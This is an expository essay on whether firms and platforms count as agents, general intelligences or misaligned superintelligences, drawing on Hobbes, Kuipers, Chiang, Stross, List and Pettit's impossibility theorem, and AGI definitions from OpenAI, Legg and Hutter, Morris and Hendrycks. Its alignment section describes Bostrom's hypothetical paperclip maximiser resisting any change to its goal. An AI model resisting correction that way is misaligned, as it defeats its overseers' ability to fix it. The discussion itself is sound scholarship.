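# Can a firm or a large technology platform count as a general intelligence?

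## The claim that corporations are already artificial minds

A firm is any organisation of people, rules and tools that makes and sells things under common direction. A corporation is a firm with its own legal personality, which means it can own property, sign contracts and stand trial separately from the people who work there. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a large corporation is already an artificial mind, because it takes in information, does things no single person could do, and pursues goals that differ from people's. Some of them extend the claim to states, markets or platforms. Platforms are the digital systems through which a firm such as Amazon or Facebook connects outside sellers, users and advertisers, using software to rank and match them.

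If corporations are already artificial minds, then what many people fear or hope for from AI research has existed for centuries. But "mind" covers several properties, and a company might have one of them and lack the rest.

### From Leviathan to "slow AI"

The comparison is older than the computer. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes reasoned that if a watch that moves by springs and wheels has a kind of artificial life, then people can build an artificial man too, and that the state is one, larger and stronger than the natural man it protects. In his account, sovereignty is the state's soul, magistrates are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, counsellors are its memory, and the laws are its artificial reason and will.

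Three centuries later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), turned the idea into a warning. In the early 1950s he warned that people who hand their decisions to a machine may get exactly what they asked for, like the father in a horror story who wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He applied this to armies, bureaus and corporations too, which he considered machines of flesh and blood with people as their parts.

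Both men were speaking figuratively, but the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers made the idea a technical claim in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). A leading AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, and Kuipers argued that corporations meet this definition. They store knowledge in databases, memos and, mostly, the heads of their staff. They draw conclusions through business processes and spend resources on plans. A large corporation is also distinct from even its most powerful member, as Apple showed when it fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers put governments, unions and churches in the same genus. But he said that a corporation is not a person, is probably not conscious, and has no imagination of its own, so it needs someone like Jobs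 to imagine a product that does not exist yet.

The idea reached a wide public late in 2017, when three writers published versions of it. Jeremy Lent wrote *AI Has Already Taken Over. It's Called the Corporation* for the news site Common Dreams. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction author Ted Chiang wrote that we are already surrounded by machines with no insight into their own behaviour, and that we call them corporations. The novelist Charles Stross described corporations as very old and very slow AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when a British act let anyone register a company for a fee. Cory Doctorow, introducing the talk on Boing Boing (2017), counted himself and Chiang among those who already thought of companies as "slow AIs".

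All three based the resemblance on the pursuit of money at other people's expense. Writers have continued to make the comparison. The subtitle of David Runciman's *The Handover* (2023) lists corporations, states and AIs together, and Punya Mishra's *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025) recommends Stross's version to readers interested in education.

### The borrowed vocabulary

These writers use terms from AI research. General intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of tasks. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, lacked it because it could only play chess. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an artificial system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks.

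Definitions of AGI differ in ways that matter here. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) describes general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level wherever humans, "or collections of humans", perform well. Including collections makes the standard much higher, because no single person can run an airline or build a chip factory, but groups of people routinely do both. Under Russell's definition, organisations are therefore already part of the standard for AI, whether or not anyone would call them intelligent.

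Superintelligence is a higher standard than general intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as an intellect far better than the cleverest people at almost everything, from scientific research to dealing with others and making wise decisions. The definition allows for a single computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else, so it does not exclude an organisation merely because of what the organisation is made of.

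Alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue what the people it serves or affects want. A misaligned system pursues goals that conflict with theirs. Nobody can write down everything people want, so designers usually settle for a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what they want, such as clicks instead of good articles, exam scores instead of learning, or profit instead of useful products. While the system is weak, raising the number mostly helps people too. A more capable system finds more ways to raise the number, including some that help nobody. Russell thinks a highly competent machine and people who specify their wishes incompletely are enough for catastrophe, even if the machine has no malice and never forms plans of its own.

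The standard illustration is Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose one goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories, without bearing anyone ill will. The goal is deliberately arbitrary. According to the discussion site LessWrong, it makes a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because making paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, stirs no feelings.

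Bostrom's paperclip story speaks only of a well-meaning team that makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, though many readers assume that somebody told the machine to make paperclips. Lent's version is closer to what those readers assume, in that people designed the corporation to maximise returns to investors, and it does. The inventor and computer scientist Danny Hillis (2015) is closer to Bostrom's text. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, he wrote that people built governments and corporations to serve them, but were imperfect designers and ended up with organisations that had developed goals of their own. If a company has a bad target, the remedy is a better one, but that may not help much if its goals drift whatever the founders write into the charter.

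### Four claims in one

The sentence "corporations are already misaligned superintelligences" contains four claims: a firm is an agent, it is generally intelligent, it is superintelligent, and it is misaligned. These claims should be judged separately, although people tend to accept or reject them together. The example of an imaginary retailer with a few thousand shops and a network of warehouses shows why.

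An agent, in the fuller sense used here, represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts to bring its surroundings into line with those goals. The retailer's sales records and forecasts loosely represent the world, and it orders stock and sets prices to meet annual targets. When a heatwave empties the shelves of electric fans, more fans arrive, perhaps without any single employee deciding that they should. Even if this makes the retailer an agent, it implies very little about how intelligent the retailer is, because the basic technical sense of "agent" is much less demanding. Russell applies the word to corporations and nations, but also to thermostats. This retailer might be able only to stock shelves and undercut its rivals.

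A more versatile company might employ lawyers, engineers, pharmacists, cooks and programmers, and its managers could set any of them to work on a problem that is new to the company. There is a fair case that such a company has general intelligence, though this largely depends on whether the skills it hires count as its own. It still need not be superintelligent. Its legal advice is only as good as its best lawyer can give, and hiring nine hundred more lawyers would get more contracts done but might not produce one brilliant argument.

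Bostrom made much the same point in 2003, in the paper whose paperclip example Lent borrowed in 2017. He wrote that corporations and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They can do things no individual can, but they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one person. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The example fits companies less well, since a company can have a spokesman answer the telephone, but the caller is then dealing with one person's intelligence.

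Even if the retailer does outperform the best human minds in practically every field, we can't infer from this how it will use that ability. Its customers might own it, and it might sell good food cheaply, pay its staff well and keep the rivers clean. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose supreme goal is to serve humanity, and he thought its motives would depend on what its designers put in. Large ordinary firms can also have different goals. Lent himself cites the Mondragon cooperative in Spain, with revenues above €12 billion, as a big business that does not put shareholder wealth first.

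So each claim can be true while the next is false, and the last can also be true without the two before it. A smaller, middling retailer with dull management might dump its waste in the river because the fines cost less than proper disposal. That retailer is neither general nor brilliant, but its aims conflict with those of everybody downstream. Misalignment requires a goal, or something that works like one, so the last claim depends on the claim about agency but not on any claim about intelligence.

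This helps in reading the literature, because writers often defend different parts of the bundle. Kuipers asserts that corporations are agents but denies that they must put profit above everything, since the law lets directors weigh other interests if they can justify doing so by the long-term value to shareholders. Chiang takes nearly the opposite position. He concedes that corporations do not operate autonomously and that the people in charge can presumably see what they are doing, but he objects that capitalism does not reward them for acting on it. The two could agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether it resembles a dangerous AI.

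### Three ways to use the comparison

Some people conclude that corporations are the real danger and that worry about AI is misdirected. Lent argues this outright. Chiang says he is far more concerned about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a superintelligence emerging. Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, asked why people work on rules for hypothetical machines instead of working out how to control the superpowerful organisations they already have, which he thought should be easier.

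Others find the same likeness reassuring. In a short 2015 piece for Edge, *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, the physicist Garrett Lisi called corporations sociopaths that have done great damage and great good, mostly within the law. He expected computers to take over the running of companies gradually. Superhuman machines would be expensive and use a lot of electricity, he argued, so they would have to make money, and they would do so by selling people what they want, "at least for a while". This reassurance depends on law and competition continuing to constrain the machines, as Lisi half admits when he says he is much more frightened of a superintelligent government, because governments write their own laws. The psychologist Alison Gopnik made a similar argument from history in reply to Hillis in 2019. She said that large companies and nation states arrived with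 industrialisation, and that people on average became healthier and safer. Hillis answered that the outcome depends on the balance of power, which technology may be tipping towards corporations.

A third group sees corporations as a warning about AI. Hillis took this view in 2015, when he wrote that organisations serve people imperfectly and have outgrown people's ability to fully understand and control them, and that thinking machines will be like that, "only more so". In an interview carried by the NZ Herald, Russell suggested thinking of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with human components. He said it pursued a fixed objective, profit, and won.

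In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued that the likeness between companies and AI is no reason to dismiss fears about AI. He agreed that companies and future AIs are both non-human optimisers and so will have things in common. But fusion power plants also have things in common with stars, and nobody infers that fusion plants are impossible because stars are the *real* ones. A reader commented under the post that Chiang's subject was capitalism and that AI was only the lens, which is fair to most of the essay. But Chiang also says that the fears reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue, and need not reflect a real threat. The comparison with corporations does not support that claim. His separate reason, that "superintelligence" is so vague that it could take almost any form,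 is an argument about AI and does not depend on the comparison.

Which of these uses is justified depends on which of the four claims are true. If firms are agents with poor aims but are no cleverer than their staff in most fields, then the long record of company law, taxes and trade unions shows how people restrain something roughly as clever as themselves. That record offers little reassurance about a far cleverer machine. If large firms are instead superintelligent, then people have lived beside superintelligence for generations, which is evidence, though rather ambiguous, that people can survive it.

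The claim also affects how AGI is defined. If an ordinary company qualifies, then on Stross's dates AGI is between about 180 and 470 years old, and every forecast of its arrival must be about something else. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a reason to exclude companies. One possible reason is that companies consist of people, but that may not always be true. In 2012 Kuipers imagined a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or shareholders. Another reason, from Bostrom, is that a company's parts are too loosely joined to form one intellect. But a large collection of limited AI programs working together might be loosely joined too, and the same rule would then exclude it, however much the programs could do together.

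## Agency: when a firm has beliefs and goals of its own

Philosophers have argued for about half a century over whether a firm can be an agent. The most developed theory comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit. Their standard example of an agent is a small robot whose only goal is to keep the glasses, cups and bottles on a table upright. When its sensors detect a fallen bottle, the robot registers the bottle's position and size, moves to it and stands it up. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, compares the robot with a sunflower. The sunflower follows the sun just as dependably but doesn't count as an agent, because it responds to only one kind of change, whereas the robot adjusts its movements to bottles of different shapes and at different distances.

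In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) sets three conditions for agency: having beliefs about how things are, having goals, and being able to act on those goals in line with the beliefs. The conditions don't specify what the agent consists of or whether it feels anything. They also allow for mistakes. A robot that misjudges a bottle's position in poor light, or knocks a glass to the floor, is still an agent if it mostly succeeds in normal conditions. Pettit's demand for flexibility makes this standard stricter than the textbook definition that Kuipers applied to corporations, and Russell's thermostat would probably fail it.

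### What a group needs

A group of people can meet these conditions if it has a settled way of forming goals and beliefs, revising them when circumstances change, and getting its members to act on them. The members have to go along with this knowingly, which Pettit thinks distinguishes the group from a hive of bees, whose members follow more or less mechanical routines. But they do not have to like it. Someone who takes a factory job to avoid starving is still part of the firm, as long as he foresees that doing what he is told will contribute to what the firm does.

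In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can act for its own reasons because it has an internal decision structure. This consists of a chart of who holds which post and answers to whom, and rules for recognising when a decision is the corporation's own. He imagined three executives of Gulf Oil voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. Before the vote they receive many reports, plans and legal opinions, in which drafting and review have diluted any private motives the writers had. On his account, if the executives vote to join in the authorised way and the decision fits company policy, Gulf has joined the cartel for Gulf's reasons, even if one of the three voted yes only to please his boss.

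French concluded that corporations are moral persons and that lynch mobs, which have no such structure, are not. Pfeiffer, in *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood*, objected that the two differ at most in degree, and that sorting actual groups into French's two classes takes a pragmatic judgement. This objection is a bigger problem for a theory of moral persons than for a theory of agency, since a group could easily be more or less of an agent, just as a settlement can be more or less of a town.

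French's structure explains how a vote among executives can count as the company's decision, but it doesn't show that the company's view could differ from the views of the people in it. If the two never differ, talk of what Gulf believes is only shorthand for what its executives believe.

### The discursive dilemma

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed how a difference can arise. Three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree beforehand that the sacrifice is right if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. They then judge as follows.

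| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each worker is consistent, since each rejects one premise and therefore rejects the sacrifice. But each premise passes by two votes to one, while the conclusion that follows from them fails by three votes to none. This can happen because a different pair of workers accepts each premise, and nobody accepts all three. If the group adopts every majority view as its own, it holds that the danger is serious, that the guard would work, that the loss is bearable, and that it should not buy the guard.

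Legal scholars had noticed the problem earlier, in courts where several judges decide a case together. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, while only one accepts both points and so finds the defendant liable. List and Pettit saw that the problem affects any group that has to answer connected questions, even if the questions come up at different times. A party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it has to vote in September on cutting other spending, the earlier votes have already committed it to an answer that most of its members may reject.

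### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is not the only method with this flaw. List and Pettit considered any group of two or more people who judge a set of propositions that includes at least P, Q, "P and Q", and the negation of "P and Q". They assumed that every member's judgements are complete (for each proposition, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed, which means that the member also accepts any proposition in the set that follows from the ones already accepted. They then looked for a rule that turns the members' judgements into a group judgement with the same three virtues, while also meeting three conditions:

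- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of such members.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if members swap their judgements with one another, so no person's view carries special weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and depends on it in the same way for every proposition.

They prove that no such rule exists. For three members, the reason is easy to see. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the group's verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many people accept it. Suppose one member accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and another only Q. Then P, Q, and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept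 "P and Q", which implies P, but it has rejected P.

The argument extends to larger odd-numbered groups if members join in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither. In an even-numbered group, a tie over "P and Q" is enough, because the proposition and its negation then have equal support and the group must accept both or neither. Requiring a two-thirds majority or unanimity doesn't avoid the problem, because those rules also meet the three conditions.

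List and Pettit admitted that systematicity is the condition people are most likely to question. In *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation* (2005), Dietrich and List later proved a similar result without it, using a condition that, roughly, stops the rule from favouring a proposition over its negation.

Real groups can keep their positions consistent by giving up one of the conditions. If members can be ordered from left to right so that the supporters of each proposition are all on one side of its opponents, majority voting gives consistent results, and a group with an odd number of members adopts the opinions of the person in the middle. This gives up universal domain, because it works only when members happen to agree to this extent. Many companies give up anonymity by implicitly trusting the directors to keep the company's positions consistent. A group can give up systematicity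 by voting only on the premises and accepting whatever follows, provided that its members can agree on which questions are the premises.

A group can also give up completeness and have no view on some matters. If there are k questions, a group never contradicts itself if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. The workers face four questions, so the group could accept only what more than three quarters of them accept, which in a group of three means everyone. They would turn down the sacrifice and have no collective opinion about the danger, the guard or the money. List and Pettit thought most groups with a rule like this would never get anything done.

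### A mind of its own

Pettit suggests that members treat each vote as provisional and check it against earlier ones. If it clashes, they discuss whether to drop it or an earlier vote. Whichever they drop, the group ends up with at least one view that a majority of its members voted against. Pettit says such a group has a mind of its own.

Voting on premises can even lead a group to a decision that none of its members supports. If the three workers decide this way, they give up the pay rise and buy the guard, although none of them is in favour. The payroll office then withholds the money and an electrician fits the guard. An outsider who asked each worker about the sacrifice would predict the opposite of what the company does.

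List argues that the group's view on the pay rise need not be a function of the members' views on that question alone. This is a fairly modest claim, because the members' judgements on all the questions, together with the voting rule, still determine the group's view.

The argument that a firm has beliefs and goals of its own does not apply to every firm. A group that relies on its members being like-minded has the views of its middle member, and a group that refers every question to a single authority has that person's views. Pettit concedes that a group with a dictator might be one individual acting through many willing helpers. A start-up whose founder decides everything may therefore be an agent only in the sense that the founder is. A large company with a board, committees, written policies and a record of past commitments is a much better candidate for being an agent in its own right.

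### The same program on different hardware

List thinks that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence. Many philosophers of mind hold that agency depends on how a system works and can exist in different materials. List counts three so far: biological in animals, electronic in robots, and social in organisations, where people, voting rules and reporting lines serve the function that circuits serve in robots. On this view, companies are agents in the same literal sense as AI systems. Both collect information from many sources, and both must keep their beliefs consistent as a whole and update them when the world changes.

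List also points out that group agents and AI systems depend on people differently. People are parts of a group agent, so the group can't act unless some of them do. People usually create an AI system without being parts of it, and once switched on it may run for a long time with little or no human help. A company's staff can refuse an order or leak a document, so in that respect an AI system can be more independent of people than a company is. List also distinguishes agency from moral agency, which requires the capacity to reason about what one ought to do. The bottle-lifting robot lacks that capacity, and a company may lack it too, even if it is an agent.

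### Legal persons and conscious beings

Legal personhood doesn't make a corporation an agent. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes several theories of what this status is. Aggregate theories treat the corporation as shorthand for private arrangements between people. Fiction and concession theories treat it as a creation of the state, and in 1819 the US Supreme Court called it an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Realist theories hold that corporations acquire interests and identities of their own, and French's view is an extreme version of this.

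Only the realist theories require anything like a group agent, and courts rarely have to choose between the theories. The philosopher John Dewey observed a century ago that judges and legislators work without agreeing on a theory, and sometimes without having one. Legal systems often grant legal personality so that people can sue, or sign a contract with, one party instead of thousands. They have also granted it to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, though a river doesn't form beliefs and act on them. Conversely, a well-run smuggling ring might meet all of List's conditions without registering as a company.

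Consciousness is also a separate matter, because List's conditions for agency don't include experience, so a firm could be an agent whether or not it is conscious. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China linked by radio, each doing the job of one nerve cell, so that together they run an artificial body as a brain would. If the right organisation is enough for a mind, the nation as a whole should be able to feel pain, and Block thought this implausible enough to count against the theory. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argued that materialists generally accept that rabbits are conscious and that suitably complex aliens would be, and so have no good reason to exclude the United States, which monitors itself and pursues goals in sophisticated ways. When he first circulated the argument in 2012, he left open whether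 to accept its conclusion or reject materialism. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, defended a way for materialists to avoid the conclusion. One obvious option is a rule that a conscious being can't have other conscious beings as parts.

### Some hard cases

Pettit describes strangers on a beach who see a child drowning, form a human chain and pull the child out. They achieve a shared goal together, but nothing about how the group works settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been out hiking and the child was stuck on a crumbling cliff. This is because the group had no way of making plans beyond the one that everybody could see. For similar reasons, List doesn't count workers on strike or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good as group agents, even though they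 act together. If the people on the beach founded a lifeguard club, with training, a rota and somebody in charge, the way the club worked would settle what it would do with a raft.

A committee may or may not count as an agent. One that meets once to choose a prizewinner and then disbands is not much more of an agent than the people on the beach. A standing promotions committee has to judge whether each candidate is qualified, experienced and likely to get on with colleagues, and it may have to keep its rulings consistent with earlier ones. That gives it one narrow goal and a changing picture of the relevant facts, about as much as the robot has. But it gets the goal from the employer, and it may make more sense to treat the committee as part of a larger agent.

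A conglomerate whose divisions have conflicting goals is a harder case. Suppose it owns a railway that lobbies for motorway tolls and a lorry-tyre maker that lobbies against them. The conglomerate has no clear goal on tolls, and anyone trying to predict the lobbying should look at the two divisions, which may be agents in their own right. Head office might still decide every year, on fairly consistent grounds, which division gets money to expand, and might sell whichever one disappoints. The conglomerate then acts as a single agent on investment but not on tolls. If head office couldn't settle the budget either, there would be little reason to call the conglomerate an agent at all.

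States have the same trouble on a larger scale, since a foreign ministry and an army can pursue conflicting goals. Even so, scholars of international relations often explain events such as the Cold War by modelling the United States and the Soviet Union as two rational players. States can also bind themselves, which Pettit regards as an important ability of group agents. A person who acts against a belief he has professed can say that he misread his own mind. Pettit argues that a group can't use that excuse, because its official statements create the attitudes they express. If being trusted is valuable enough, the group can also pledge an intention, which rules out the further excuse of having changed its mind. A government that borrows for thirty years relies on lenders believing that its successors will keep such a pledge.

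### Is it really the people who act?

Many philosophers and social scientists think that only individuals act. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that "Russia" and "Facebook" are names for people who synchronise their behaviour. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how humans came to do this. Early humans learned to hunt with partners towards a shared goal, each with a role, while chimpanzees that hunt monkeys each seem to want the meat for themselves. Much later, shared conventions let people cooperate in the same way with strangers. Neither stage requires a group mind. Spiegel grants that it is often simpler to describe the group as one agent, but she thinks this is only a convenience, just as the laws of heat are simpler than the statistics of countless particles even though physicists can reduce those laws to the statistics.

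Her comparison doesn't quite support her, because physicists who explain temperature by the motion of particles still think that things have temperatures. List and Pettit also accept that a group does nothing unless its members do something. Spiegel has a better point about the theorem. If a voting rule produces contradictions, one could conclude that the members have failed to form a group, or look for a better rule, without bringing in a group mind. The theorem shows what a democratic group agent would have to be like, but showing that any exist takes a different argument.

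One of List's two arguments concerns responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody's legal responsibility seemed to match the harm. List thinks that treating the company itself as responsible could have closed that gap. Spiegel replies by citing the penalty of about $5 billion that US regulators imposed on Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. An employee who knew nothing about the affair may lose her job because of such a penalty. That is a good reason to be careful with corporate fines, but it leaves open whether the company itself acted. List's argument doesn't settle the question either, because the need to blame somebody is no evidence that a suitable agent exists.

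His other argument is that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. If an explanation needs a property, he says, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real, which is also why people believe in gravity. The most direct challenge is Moen's *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021), which argues that members vote strategically to gain control of their groups, and that anyone who treats the group as an agent will miss this. In an earlier article, Moen pointed out that members may misreport their beliefs on questions they care less about to win on the ones they care about more, which can leave the group with false beliefs.

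Suppose the three workers vote on the premises, and worker 1, who thinks the danger is serious but wants his pay rise, says it is slight. The premise then fails by two votes to one, and he gets his pay rise. The group now officially believes that the danger is slight, although two of its three members think it is serious. It would probably still accept a free guard, because worker 1 would then have no reason to lie, but anyone who took its official belief at face value would expect it to refuse.

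Defenders of group agency can reply that individual people also hold false beliefs and say things they don't mean. But List's argument requires that treating firms as agents be indispensable for explaining what they do, so it is weaker wherever office politics explains more than the firm's supposed beliefs and goals. How often that happens probably depends on what one wants to explain. An airline's goals and its knowledge of the market may be enough to predict whether it will match a rival's fare cut, but explaining why it bought the wrong aircraft may require knowing which executive owed another a favour.

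Someone who accepts all of Moen's examples could still call group agency a useful fiction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett sees little difference between such a fiction and real agency, because he counts a system as an agent if treating it as one yields many good predictions. List regards predictive success only as evidence of agency. The disagreement matters for metaphysics, but much less for predicting what a firm will do.

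A more practical worry is that real firms are too muddled to have stable goals. Sales managers promise what engineers can't build, and a new chief executive may scrap the old one's strategy in a week. List answers that even deep and lasting power struggles don't count against agency, as long as we still have to treat the firm as an agent to explain its overall behaviour. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. This supports his case less than it seems to, because economists who use that model assume that the firm is coherent and seeks profit, which may not be true of a real firm.

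It helps to hold firms to the same standard as people, who may save for retirement and gamble in the same week. If a company pays its debts on time for fifty years under a dozen chief executives, it is reasonable to say that it aims to pay its debts, even if it has no steady policy on anything else. The claim that it wants to dominate its industry would need separate evidence, such as a record of giving up other things for that end under several managements.

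## General intelligence: what happens when definitions of AGI are applied to a firm

Agency takes little intelligence, as the bottle-lifting robot shows. To be generally intelligent, a firm must also be able to achieve goals across a wide range of tasks. AI researchers have written several definitions to settle whether a machine can do this, and one can apply them to a firm too. Suppose a company has enough structure to count as an agent and employs 100,000 people, including lawyers, engineers, pharmacists, cooks and programmers. Under most of the definitions, whether it counts as generally intelligent depends on one or two words that have little to do with its abilities.

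### Achieving goals in any environment

The broadest definition is also the most mathematical. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drew on the definitions of many psychologists and AI researchers and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings.

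- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total can't exceed 1.
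- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the final score. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and that respects the limit on reward.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

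The weights favour agents that look for simple explanations first, like a person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and expects 10. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complicated one. A crude program that remembers which actions worked last time would score higher, since it can get at least some points in almost any environment.

The company can take this test because Legg and Hutter place no limits on what happens inside the agent. They mention that the agent could be a person pushing buttons on a keyboard, so it could also be a head office whose staff decide together which button to push. The agent and the environment take turns, so the company could spend a month on every move without lowering its score.

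A company's size doesn't help much in simple environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses between up and down and gets a reward whenever it switches. A bright child would soon see the pattern, and 100,000 employees couldn't do much better. The company has an advantage in complicated environments, where it can assign a team of mathematicians to find the pattern. An environment that takes twenty more bits to describe counts only about a millionth as much toward the score, although there are many more such environments. The company should outscore its employees, but nobody can say by how much, because no program can compute the complexity K of every environment.

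The formula also sets no passing score. Its scale runs from agents that act at random up to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the best expected result, and which no computer could run. Both the company and Deep Blue have a place on this scale. The formula can only exclude things that are not agents, and its requirements for being an agent are even weaker than those in the textbook definition that Kuipers used, since somebody who picks every action by tossing a coin also qualifies.

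### Outperforming people at paid work

In OpenAI's charter, the term AGI refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". There is a decent case that the imaginary company meets the performance part of this definition. It can build a bridge or run a chain of pharmacies better than one person could. No single firm does most kinds of work, but this one could enter many new trades by hiring people who know them.

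Whether a company outperforms humans depends on what "humans" means. A company outperforms any one person at a great many jobs, but it can't outperform people in whatever groups they choose to form, because it is one of those groups.

"Highly autonomous" is also ambiguous, and whether the company meets the definition depends on which meaning is used. The company sets its own plans without outside instruction, so in one sense it is more autonomous than a chatbot that waits for a question. But it acts only through its staff, so it has no autonomy if the term means working without people. OpenAI very likely intends this second meaning, since a definition that compares systems with humans makes little sense if the humans are part of the system.

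According to The Decoder, which cited reporting by The Information, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once also required that, to count as AGI, systems generate around $100 billion in returns for early investors. Apple makes about that much profit in a year. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reject profit as a test because a narrow technology like the iPhone can bring in billions without being generally intelligent. A company would do better on this condition than on any other, which is also a good reason to reject it.

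### Matching skilled adults

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, examined nine definitions of AGI. They objected to OpenAI's because some tasks that require intelligence have no clear economic value, and because a machine might be able to do a job but not be used for it, for legal or social reasons. They prefer to judge a system by what it could do.

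"Levels of AGI" proposes a scheme that rates systems on generality and performance. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its performance is measured against adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of adults fluent in English.

| Level | Performance on most tasks | General systems at this level in 2023 |
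|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not rated | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | ChatGPT, Gemini and others |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | none |

The company might reach Level 3 on performance. It sends legal questions to its better lawyers and programming to its better programmers. It can acquire a skill by training people or hiring them, and it can call in consultants when it lacks the expertise, which matters because Morris and colleagues want an AGI to know when to ask for help. A single person might not even reach Level 2, because hardly anyone drafts contracts, writes software and translates Tamil better than half of the people who do those things.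 The level reached depends on which tasks are on the list, which Morris and colleagues leave open.

However, the company can't get past Level 0 because it doesn't count as AI. Amazon Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where software can hand small tasks to human workers, and Morris and colleagues class it as "General Non-AI". The company belongs in the same category, since it also gets its results from people.

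This is hard to reconcile with the scheme's first principle, which is to look at what a system can do and not at how it does it. The principle could be applied only to machines, but then somebody has to say what counts as a machine. Suppose the company replaces its staff one at a time with programs that do each job exactly as well. At some point it would jump from Level 0 to Level 3 although its abilities hadn't changed, and the scheme has no rule for finding that point. Its separate scale of autonomy, which has six levels from a human doing everything to a fully autonomous AI, doesn't provide one either. That scale describes ways of using AI, and people could keep an AGI at a low level of autonomy.

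### Matching one educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this by testing ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 per cent of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. By their count, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

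Google DeepMind, where Morris and colleagues devised their levels of AGI, has since taken a similar approach. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, and argues that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance.

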